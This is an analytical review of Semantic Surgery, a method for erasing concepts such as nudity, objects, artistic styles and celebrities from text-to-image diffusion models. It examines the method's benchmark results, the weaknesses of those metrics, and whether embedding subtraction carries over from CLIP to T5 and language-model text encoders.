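Xiong and colleagues tested Semantic Surgery mainly on pictures, which are what people who need concept removal care about. Their benchmarks cover objects, nudity, artistic styles and celebrities, and all use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model far behind current image generators. They chose it because almost all earlier work on concept removal had used it, which makes the methods easier to compare. Saha and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

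### Ten everyday objects

The object test uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an image dataset with classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Xiong and colleagues removed each class in turn and generated images from three kinds of prompt:

- plain prompts for the removed class, such as "A photo of a cat";
- paraphrased prompts for the removed class, which ChatGPT wrote;
- paraphrased prompts for the other nine classes.

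An object detector called OWL-ViT then looked for the class that each prompt described. It should rarely find the removed class (completeness) and should still find the other nine (locality). The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages:

H = 3 / (1/(100 − a) + 1/(100 − b) + 1/c),

where a and b are the detection rates for the removed class with plain and paraphrased prompts, and c is the rate for the other classes. A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs, so a method can't make up for poor locality by removing the target more thoroughly.

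The table compares Semantic Surgery with MACE and Receler, which trains small add-on modules for the generator. The "image check" in the last row is an optional step in which a detector inspects the finished picture.

| | Removed class found, plain prompts | Removed class found, paraphrased prompts | Other classes found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.33% | |
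| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% | 79.09% | 87.13 |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% | 81.58% | 88.74 |
| Semantic Surgery, subtraction only | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.38% | 92.18 |
| Semantic Surgery with image check | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.56% | 93.58 |

These are very good results. The detector finds only 87.33% of the other objects even in unedited images, so a method that removed every target and changed nothing else would score about 95.4. Subtraction alone beats MACE and Receler overall and leaves the other nine classes as recognisable as before.

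However, the prompts for the other nine classes don't include the removed class, so the locality figure mostly measures whether the detection step leaves unrelated prompts unchanged. None of the three percentages measures whether the beach stays in the image when the method removes the dog from "a dog on a beach".

The paraphrases may also be fairly easy. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of removal methods, reports that MACE removes objects with 98.6% accuracy when the prompt names the object, but only 70.5% when the prompt is a long description. On Xiong and colleagues' paraphrases, MACE succeeded 86.2% of the time. The two tests use different objects, but MACE's lower score on long descriptions suggests that they would be a harder test for Semantic Surgery too.

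### Nudity

For nudity, Xiong and colleagues used the 4,703 prompts of I2P and targeted "nude" and its three near-synonyms together. NudeNet, an automatic detector, counted eight kinds of exposed body part in the images, including only detections with a confidence of at least 0.6. The unedited model's images had 751 detections. MACE reduced this to 123, SAFREE to 82, a version of ESD (which fine-tunes the generator) to 55, and Semantic Surgery with the image check to 1.

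Armpits, bellies and feet, which most people wouldn't call nudity, account for 387 of the 751 detections, and one picture can produce several detections. Cai and colleagues divide the prompts into seven categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether Semantic Surgery can remove any of those.

To check whether the method harms results for ordinary prompts, they generated images from 30,000 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. FID, which here compares the generated images with real photographs, improved from 14.04 to 12.2, which they present as a gain in image quality. The CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.75, so the images matched their captions slightly less well.

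Both changes suggest a problem with detection. The method should leave a harmless caption's embedding unchanged, so it must have edited some of these captions. Dai and colleagues also ran the method without the image check and got an FID of 13.45 and a CLIP score of 30.71, so the text-based detection seems to cause at least part of the change.

### A hundred artists and a hundred celebrities

The tests on artists and celebrities don't use the image check, so they depend entirely on detecting the concept in the text and subtracting it. Xiong and colleagues based the design of these tests on the MACE paper and also took most of the results for competing methods from it.

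For styles, there are 100 artists to remove and 100 to keep, and every prompt has the form "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. The measure is the CLIP score between the image and this prompt, which should fall for the first group and stay high for the second. The overall score is the second average minus the first:

| | Removed artists | Kept artists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
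| Unedited model | 29.63 | 28.90 | |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 8.09 |

ESD-u, the version of ESD from the nudity test, lowers the score for removed artists the most but damages the other styles just as badly. Semantic Surgery hardly affects the artists it should keep. The low score for removed artists is harder to interpret because these prompts specify only a style, so any picture without that style would score low, including a ruined one. The test can't show whether a village or a vase of sunflowers survives when the method removes van Gogh from a prompt that includes one.

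In the celebrity test, the researchers removed 1, 5, 10 or 100 people and used a face-recognition model to identify the person in each image. With 100 people removed, the model recognised about 0.5% of them and about 93.6% of the 100 people the method should keep. The harmonic mean of removal and preservation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.965, compared with 0.892 for MACE and 0.441 for Receler.

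Since Semantic Surgery subtracts only the names it detects, the long list mainly tests whether the detection step can tell 200 names apart. That is still useful to a company with a long list of banned names. Methods that change the weights must apply all 100 edits to the same generator, where they can interfere with each other.

### Trees beside an empty road

A concept may still appear in the image even when the text has been edited perfectly. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the prompt is "a road" and the concept to remove is "tree". The prompt doesn't mention trees, so the method has nothing to subtract. The generator draws trees anyway, because roads and trees often appear together in its training images. Xiong and colleagues call this latent concept persistence.

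The image check is meant to solve this problem:

1. Edit the prompt embedding as usual and generate an image.
2. Run a detector on the image to look for each forbidden concept.
3. If it finds none, return the image.
4. Otherwise, combine the concepts found in the image with those found in the text, encode them as one text such as "tree, car", and compute the concept direction again.
5. Set the strength of the subtraction to the highest score among these concepts. A concept's score is its presence score in the text or the detector's confidence, whichever is higher.
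6. Subtract the new direction from the original prompt embedding and generate a second image.

For "a road", the second image has no trees, but this doesn't follow from the argument for subtraction. In that argument, the ideal result is the embedding of the same prompt without the concept. "A road" doesn't mention trees, so its original embedding is already the ideal. Subtracting "tree" moves the embedding away from this ideal and gives it a negative amount of tree. The second pass therefore works more like a negative prompt, and it relies on the generator responding sensibly to embeddings that no real caption has.

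#### How much the image check contributes

With subtraction alone, 47 of the 751 nudity detections remained. Adding the image check reduced them to 1. Xiong and colleagues attribute this improvement to latent concept persistence, but the 47 have two other possible explanations. The text-based detection may have missed the concept in some prompts, or the subtraction may have failed to remove a concept that was detected. The second pass runs in all three cases, so the result doesn't show which occurred. Publishing the presence scores of the prompts behind these detections would help distinguish them.

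The final count also favours the image check, because NudeNet both triggers the second pass and scores the results. The loop regenerates images that would count against the method, and any nudity that NudeNet misses in the loop also goes uncounted in the final score. For objects, Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by using different detectors for the loop and the final measurement. The improvement was smaller, from 4.0% to 1.5% with plain prompts and from 6.4% to 2.0% with paraphrases.

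In the object tests, lowering the activation level from 0.5 to 0.05, so that weaker signs of a concept triggered the subtraction, reduced failures on paraphrased prompts from 6.4% to 3.5%. Missed detections therefore explain almost half of those failures. Failures on plain prompts stayed at 4.0%, so missed detections did not cause them.

The published formulas don't fully explain how the second pass helps with plain prompts. Raising the activation level to 0.95 adds only half a percentage point to the failures, so almost all plain prompts must already have presence scores above 0.95. The strength can't exceed 1 and the target is still the same single word, so the second pass should subtract almost exactly the same vector as the first. Part of the improvement may come from generating another picture, if the second pass starts from different random noise. A control that generated a second image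 without changing the edit would measure this effect.

#### Time and detector errors

On the RTX 4090, the method takes 3.21 seconds per image without the image check and 6.43 seconds when it always runs a second pass. On the nudity prompts it averaged 4.09 seconds, about the same as SAFREE. If the second pass accounts for all the extra time, it ran on about 27% of the prompts. This is surprising because the 47 detections left after subtraction can come from at most 1% of the prompts. The loop may run a second pass for weaker signs of nudity than the final count includes, or the extra time may have another cause.

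The image check also makes locality depend on the detector. The object detector in the loop sometimes mistakes trucks for automobiles. When the method is meant to remove automobiles, this mistake can trigger a second pass that damages a correct picture of a truck. After the method removed automobiles, OWL-ViT recognised the other nine classes in 79.78% of images, compared with 87.56% for the unedited model. Automobile removal accounts for more than two fifths of the average loss in locality across the ten classes.

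Some concepts have no reliable detector to use in the loop. Xiong and colleagues, for example, had none for artistic styles. A company that wants to remove a style has to rely on subtraction alone or train a detector first.

### What other researchers found

The most useful rerun is by Dai and colleagues, who used Semantic Surgery as the baseline for their own method. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without the image check and counted 46 nudity detections on the same 4,703 prompts, almost the same as the 47 that Xiong and colleagues reported for subtraction alone. Nobody seems to have repeated the result with the image check, so the original paper is still the only evidence that adding the check leaves a single detection.

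Results for removal methods don't always agree this well. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran AdaVD on the same prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted 582 detections, compared with 665 without any edit. AdaVD's FID was 163, so it also badly degraded ordinary pictures. By contrast, Saha and colleagues found that AdaVD left nudity in only 2.1% of images from direct prompts, with an FID of 15.5. Such a large difference probably comes from the setup rather than the method.

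*ActErase* doesn't include Semantic Surgery, but it shows how much other methods have improved. Its method replaces some of the generator's internal activations and reduces the number of detections from 665 to 6 without inspecting the finished image. STEREO and TRCE, which train the generator, reduce it to 9 and 18. Next to these results, 47 detections no longer looks exceptional, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different versions of Stable Diffusion.

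Dai and colleagues also tested Semantic Surgery on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object to remove. It measures three things, separately for styles and objects:

- how often a classifier no longer finds the target;
- how often it still recognises other concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the removal of a style;
- how often it still recognises concepts of the other kind, such as objects after the removal of a style.

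Semantic Surgery averaged 95.49% over the six numbers, compared with 94.03% for SAeUron, the best earlier method in the comparison. The lead comes mainly from removing objects, where Semantic Surgery succeeded 90.2% of the time and SAeUron 78.8%. Removal was still less complete than in the original tests. The classifier detected the target in 7.3% of images after a style was removed and in 9.8% after an object was removed.

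The results are much worse on SEE, which uses 79 objects and 5,056 variations on them, many with attributes such as colours. Semantic Surgery scored 25.30 for how much of the target remains, compared with 92.70 for the unedited model. The weight-editing methods MACE and RECE scored 28.68 and 23.08, so Semantic Surgery doesn't have the large lead over such methods that it had on CIFAR-10.

On prompts that name a narrower or related concept, such as the poodle, Semantic Surgery's score of 29.54 is much better than those of the six weight-editing methods, which score between 81 and 85, hardly better than no edit at all. Subtracting a direction computed from a general word seems to remove more specific concepts much better than changing the weights does.

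The third part of SEE comes closest to testing how subtraction affects the rest of a prompt. Its prompts combine the target with something to preserve, and it measures whether the target's attributes move to the preserved object, as when the yellow of a removed car ends up on a tree. Prompts about a single object can't reveal this problem. The unedited model scored 35.01, the weight-editing methods scored between 52 and 62, and Semantic Surgery scored 82.22.

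However, Dai and colleagues may not have run exactly the same method. Their formula for the baseline averages the directions of the terms it selects, whereas the original method encodes all the active concepts as one text. This makes no difference with one term, but it could affect the SEE results if the baseline selected several.

Xiong and colleagues report that adversarial prompts succeeded against their method in only 1.05% of 380 attempts. But Saha and colleagues compared 15 methods and found this one mostly vulnerable to such prompts.

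### What successful removal proves about the embedding

Xiong and colleagues cite the image results as evidence for their assumption that the embeddings are nearly additive. The results support it, but less strongly than the high scores suggest, because an embedding can be far from the correct one and still produce an image without a dog.

The object benchmark is easy enough that a much cruder method, which uses no concept direction, could outscore subtraction. Suppose we keep Semantic Surgery's detection step but, whenever it detects the target, replace the user's prompt with the empty prompt instead of subtracting. If the empty prompt never produces the target, only missed detections can cause failures, and these can account for at most the 6.4% of paraphrased prompts on which subtraction alone failed. The other nine classes would be as recognisable as they are with subtraction, at 87.38%.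 The overall score would then be between 93.4 and 95.4, compared with 92.18 for subtraction alone.

This method would be useless in practice, because a request for a dog on a beach would return a random picture. But it shows that a method can score well overall even if embeddings aren't additive, and even without a meaningful concept direction.

Semantic Surgery's own results also show that the generator tolerates sizeable errors in the embedding. In the sensitivity test, subtracting about 60% of the concept direction removed objects about as well as subtracting all of it. The two edited embeddings are 0.4 |v| apart, where |v| is the length of the concept direction, so at least one of them must be 0.2 |v| or more from the correct embedding. The paraphrased prompts that the lower activation level caught are further evidence, since their presence scores were below 0.5 and the method subtracted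 less than half of the direction.

A failed removal is as hard to interpret as a successful one. The trees beside the road appeared even though the embedding was exactly right, so a concept that still appears in the image doesn't prove that the embeddings are non-additive.

Subtraction alone removed the object in 96% of images from plain prompts and 93.6% from paraphrases, and Dai and colleagues found almost the same number of nudity detections. If the direction computed from the word "cat" had little to do with what the encoder adds to longer prompts about cats, subtracting it would often leave a visible cat. The direction therefore probably covers much of what causes the generator to draw the concept, over a fairly wide range of prompts. In the terms of Sonthalia and colleagues, these results are better evidence for a shared direction than for additive compositionality, because they hardly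 depend on how much of the direction the method subtracts.

A better image test would use prompts that combine the target with other content, and compare the edited image with one made from a prompt rewritten to leave out the target. For "a dog on a beach", researchers would generate one image by subtraction and another from "a beach", both from the same random noise. If the embeddings were close to additive, the two images should usually look alike, including the sand, the light and the composition. An edit that replaced the embedding with the empty prompt's would fail this test, and so would one that moved the dog's colour to something else.

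How the images are assessed also matters. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that existing measures of removal have pitfalls, and uses a vision-language model to evaluate the images instead. Such a model could check both that the dog is gone and that the beach is still there, which a nudity detector or a ten-object classifier can't do.

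## Whether the method carries over from CLIP to language-model encoders

Nearly all of these image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which encodes prompts with CLIP alone. Newer generators use language models for much or all of this encoding, and those models were mostly trained on text without images. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) argues that the design of FLUX.1, including its T5 encoder, makes earlier removal methods ineffective. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods relying on the linear separability of token vectors are hard to apply to T5-XXL, the version of T5 in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both arguments are based on how the models are built, and experiments with edited vectors give more mixed results.

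### What newer generators read

| Generator | Text encoder | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 77 token vectors |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Two CLIP models and T5-XXL | 154 or 333 token vectors and a pooled CLIP embedding |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5-XXL | T5 token vectors and a pooled CLIP embedding |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | A Mistral language model | Token vectors |
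| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also reads images | Token vectors |

In FLUX.1, the pooled CLIP embedding has 768 numbers. The generator combines it with the current denoising step and uses the result to scale and shift activations throughout the network, so it affects the whole picture. T5 supplies the detail as a sequence of token vectors that take part in the same attention as the image patches. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), this sequence holds 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's sequence in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

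A method for removing a dog from a FLUX.1 prompt therefore has to handle two inputs, and an edit like the one in Embedding Arithmetic changes only the one from CLIP.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) gives some idea of how much editing CLIP alone can achieve. Its method, HiRM, retrains the first layer of CLIP's text encoder until prompts about the target concept produce random vectors at the encoder's output. Lee, Kim and Hwang trained the encoder to remove nudity, then used it in FLUX.1 without changing T5 or the generator. On the shortest of three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only text encoder, the same method reduced it from 95.8% to zero.

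The pooled embedding evidently matters in FLUX.1, but these prompts may exaggerate how much, because the attack searches for them in CLIP's embedding space. On the I2P prompts, which real users wrote, HiRM reduced nudity in FLUX.1 only from 4.5% to 3.2%. Images matched ordinary captions as well as before.

A second version of HiRM is trained toward the embedding of a nudity prompt minus the average difference between prompts with and without nudity, instead of toward random vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 3.3% of MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 8.0% against the random version, and it changed ordinary images less. Lee and colleagues used the random version for FLUX.1, so the transfer result doesn't test subtraction.

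In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrained the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including T5, until a second network could no longer distinguish prompts with nudity from similar prompts without it. Average attack success fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, and from 66.2% to 24.5% when they moved the retrained CLIP and T5 encoders to FLUX.1. T5's output can therefore change enough to suppress a concept while the generator stays fixed. However, this change came from training, and subtracting a single vector might not produce it.

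### Why the formula doesn't fit T5 as it stands

CLIP learned to match texts with images, so its vectors mainly reflect what things look like. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) argues that T5's vectors therefore depend more on context and on which words occur together in ordinary language.

T5 also has no standard pooled embedding, which makes Semantic Surgery's presence score harder to define. For a short prompt, a score computed over the whole sequence would again depend mostly on padding, and T5's padding may contain little information about the prompt.

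*Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the average similarity between word vectors and padding vectors. It was 0.403 in older generators built around a U-Net, the network in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.024 in newer ones built around a transformer. The paper presents this as a difference between generators, but the change of text encoder from CLIP to T5 is the more likely cause, because the encoder produces the padding vectors before the generator receives them.

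Subtraction in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may work only because the padding repeats the prompt's summary. In T5, the prompt "dog" consists of the word, an end token and padding, while the empty prompt has only the end token and padding. The concept direction is therefore large at the first two positions and probably small everywhere else. Subtracting it from "a dog on a beach" would mostly change the opening "a" and leave the vector at "dog" nearly intact.

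A T5 version would have to find the word that names the concept and subtract the direction there, but other words in the prompt could still carry the concept. Farashah and colleagues point out that T5, unlike CLIP, lets every word draw on later words as well as earlier ones. In "a nude woman in a forest", even the first "a" can carry some trace of "nude". When they retrained CLIP on the concept's own words alone, attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% when they retrained it on every word.

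FLUX.1 may make little use of such traces. The experiments of Kaplan and colleagues and of Spingarn and colleagues suggest that the generator relies mostly on the vectors of the words themselves. Subtracting a concept's direction from the vectors of one or two words might therefore remove most of the concept, even though T5 spreads information both forward and backward through the prompt. Concepts expressed through synonyms or descriptions would be harder to remove, because the method first has to find the words that express them.

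### Whether cosine is the right measure

*EraseAnything++* compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 entries in its vocabulary. The similarities made little sense, and the paper concludes that T5's word vectors are unreliable for judging similarity in meaning. But a single word is an unusual input for T5, and a set of vectors can have a regular structure that cosine similarity doesn't show.

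In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch analyzed this problem mathematically in their work on the linear representation hypothesis. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far, λ, and that word's output vector, γ. In their version of the hypothesis, the shared direction lies in the space of these output vectors, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".

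The model's predictions depend only on the dot products. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, and all the predictions stay the same:

(A⁻¹)ᵀλ · Aγ = λ · γ.

A can change the angles between concepts. Suppose the direction from male to female is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If A turns each (x, y) into (x + y, y), the two directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The model behaves exactly as before, so we can't conclude from a cosine of 0.71 that it confuses gender with language.

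Park, Choe and Veitch propose a different inner product, one that puts two concepts at right angles if each can vary without the other. Under some further assumptions, they estimate it as

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary. Applying A also changes C, and the two changes cancel. In Llama 2, most pairs of unrelated concepts came out nearly at right angles under this measure.

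The same freedom exists where Stable Diffusion reads a prompt. Changing the coordinates of the text vectors, and changing the matrices that turn them into keys and values to match, would give exactly the same pictures. The consequences differ between the parts of a removal method:

- Subtraction doesn't depend on the inner product. In the new coordinates, e − v becomes Ae − Av, which is the same edit.
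- The presence score does depend on it, because it comes from a cosine.
- Projection depends on it too. With a general inner product, it becomes e − (⟨e, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v, so a different choice removes a different amount of v.

This supports using subtraction with T5. Poor cosines could make the detection step unreliable even if the subtraction still works. Detection might then need a trained classifier, such as CGCE's, or the covariance matrix C. CARE already uses a similar inverse matrix to correct its directions. But T5's vectors have 4,096 entries, so estimating C takes more than 4,096 example vectors, and probably many more for a stable inverse.

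Park, Choe and Veitch studied the vectors a language model uses to predict words, so their results don't establish that T5's prompt embeddings are additive. Guo and colleagues found some additive structure in sentence embeddings from Llama 2 and OpenAI models, but those embeddings represent each sentence with a single vector.

#### Concepts that follow a curve

Some concepts have no single direction under any inner product. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś et al., 2026) describes the days of the week as the clearest case. In language models, the seven days lie on a circle, so moving from Monday to Tuesday requires a different vector from moving from Thursday to Friday. A linear classifier can still recognise each day, so the paper calls such a concept linearly identifiable but not linearly traversable.

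They found something similar in FLUX.1. For each of several concepts, they wrote prompts for five ordered stages and generated all five images from the same noise. For hair, the stages were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. The generator's internal representations of the middle stages lay well away from the straight line between the first and last. Steering along a straight line tended to keep the original hair and then jump to the target. Steering along a learned curve gave smoother changes and better images, with an FID of 28.6 compared with 47.9 for the straight line.

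This curvature is a bigger problem for sliders than for removal, because both the straight line and the curve reached the final stage, and removing a concept completely doesn't require the stages in between. It could matter for concepts with degrees, such as nudity or violence, where the right vector may depend on how explicit the prompt is. However, the experiment measured the generator's image activations, so the curvature may arise after T5 has encoded the prompt.

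### Steering activations and editing an encoder's output

Semantic Surgery draws partly on activation engineering. In the simplest form of this technique, researchers record a language model's activations for two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and average the difference at some layer. They then add a multiple of that vector to the activations while the model writes. The remaining layers process the altered activations and can spread the change to other words or partly undo it. An edit to an encoder's output goes directly to the image generator, with no later encoder layers to change it.

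Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, point to another difference. Steering a language model usually means editing the last token, since that token determines the next word. An image generator reads the whole sequence, so the last token isn't enough. Their method therefore works on selected words:

1. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person".
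2. The method averages the encoder's output vectors over the words that express the concept, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.
3. For a new prompt, the language model picks the words to edit. To add a smile to "a man", it picks "man".
4. The method adds the direction to those words and searches for a range of strengths that changes the picture without ruining it.

Ekin and Gandelsman's method avoids the position mismatch that would make Semantic Surgery's formula fail in T5. They report that it outperforms other training-free methods and competes with trained ones on stronger generators. The prompt pairs need to be chosen carefully, because when the prompts for old people mostly described men, the direction for age also changed gender.

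These results are encouraging for arithmetic on text embeddings in general. *Text Slider* (2025) also found that plain arithmetic can control attributes, though the changes were smaller than with a trained adapter. But the direction between happy and sad replaces one value of an attribute with another and leaves the object in place. To remove a dog, the method would have to turn the vector at "dog" into something the generator ignores.

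#### Steering inside the image generator

In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text vectors keep changing inside the generator, so a method closer to activation steering is possible. Li and colleagues write pairs of prompts such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". They record the text vectors in a middle layer halfway through generation, average the differences at the words that changed, and scale the result to a fixed length. They add this same vector to every text token in several layers, at every denoising step.

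In FLUX.1, this lowered a celebrity detector's score from 0.613 to 0.014 and a nudity detector's from 0.359 to 0.023. Negative prompts lowered the celebrity score only to 0.532 and left the nudity score almost unchanged at 0.364. A fixed vector can therefore remove a concept even when T5 encodes the prompt, if the edit is made at the right place.

The effect depends heavily on which layers are edited. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has 24 layers, the celebrity score was 0.602 without an edit. Adding the vector to one early layer lowered it only to 0.395, and adding it to one middle layer did not help. Adding it to layers 3 to 10 lowered the score to 0.020. A single edit before the first layer, like Semantic Surgery's, may therefore be too weak. However, Li and colleagues computed the vector in layer 10, so it may fit the early layers less well. They also chose a replacement for each target,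 which gives the generator something natural to draw.

Maiorca's thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), includes LinEAS, a method that learns to scale and shift activations in many layers so that prompts with an unwanted concept produce the same distribution of activations as prompts without it. Subtraction is the special case in which every scale is 1 and the shift is the negative of the concept direction. LinEAS learns the edits to all these layers together, so each edit can be adjusted for the effects of earlier ones. Its developers applied it to both toxic language and image generators.

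*Wizmos* (2026) works with FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller relative of FLUX.2 [dev]. It adds an offset to the vector of one chosen word shortly before the text and image streams merge. A small network computes the offset from the desired value of an attribute, and it learns by comparing generated images with that value. Adding an offset to one word's vector can thus control an image in a recent generator, but the method had to learn the offset and varies it between denoising steps.

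### Edits to T5's own output

Two methods look for better directions in T5 by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Concept Steerers* (2025) trains one on the second-to-last layer of T5-XXL, with 65,536 entries, of which 64 are active at a time. *SAEdit* (2025) trains one on T5's final output, which the generator takes as input. Both methods rely on T5's vectors being approximately sums of parts. They learn those parts from many prompts, so their success wouldn't show that the difference between the vectors for "dog" and the empty prompt is a good direction.

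Farashah and colleagues ran SAFREE's projection on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, which allows a more direct comparison between encoders. Average attack success for nudity fell from 92.6% to 55.6% in version 1.4 and from 42.8% to 25.1% in version 3.5. Both fell by about two fifths, so this kind of linear edit remained useful with T5 added.

SAFREE's ability to leave other styles unchanged carried over less well. When it removed van Gogh's style in version 1.4, it changed his images by 0.39 on a scale of perceptual difference and other artists' images by 0.25. In version 3.5, it changed his images by 0.41 and other artists' by 0.49. The encoder may not be the cause, because SAFREE also adjusts the generator's image features and the two generators differ in many other ways.

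*Negation without Confusion* uses a method called DeRO to edit text embeddings in both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, to make prompts such as "a bakery with no bread" work. A language model writes one set of prompts that heavily feature bread and another describing bakeries without mentioning it. DeRO finds the average embedding and the main direction of variation in each set, then combines several projections. On 480 prompts with negations, an automatic score for how well the image matched the prompt rose from 0.661 to 0.842 in FLUX.1 and from 0.512 to 0.610 in Stable Diffusion 3. In a study with 32 people, DeRO's images from FLUX.1 ranked well above the unedited ones.

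Park and colleagues describe this as separating the bread from the bakery in the user's prompt. Their formulas do something rather different. Let m₀ be the average embedding of the prompts without bread and m₁ the average of those with it, and let u₀ and u₁ be the main directions of variation in the two sets. Multiplying out the projections gives

new embedding = m₀ − (m₁ − m₀) + a u₀ + b u₁,

where only the numbers a and b depend on the user's prompt. The bracket is an average concept direction, so this is a subtraction. But DeRO subtracts the direction from the average of the language model's bread-free prompts, and almost nothing of the user's own embedding remains.

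If the code follows these formulas, the results show that both generators can draw sensible pictures from embeddings well past the bread-free average. This matters because overshooting is one of the main risks of subtraction. The results don't show that subtracting a direction leaves the rest of the user's prompt intact, since the language model has already rewritten the prompt without bread.

Park and colleagues also tried projecting the bread directions out of the user's embedding, which is a better test of linear removal. This worked better in FLUX.1 as they added more example prompts, but remained unreliable in Stable Diffusion 3. They suggest that FLUX.1's embeddings separate concepts more cleanly. But both generators use T5-XXL, so T5 alone can't explain the difference. Stable Diffusion 3 also reads CLIP's token vectors, which FLUX.1 doesn't, and each generator learned separately how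 to use its text input. A direction that works for one generator may therefore fail for another that uses the same language model.
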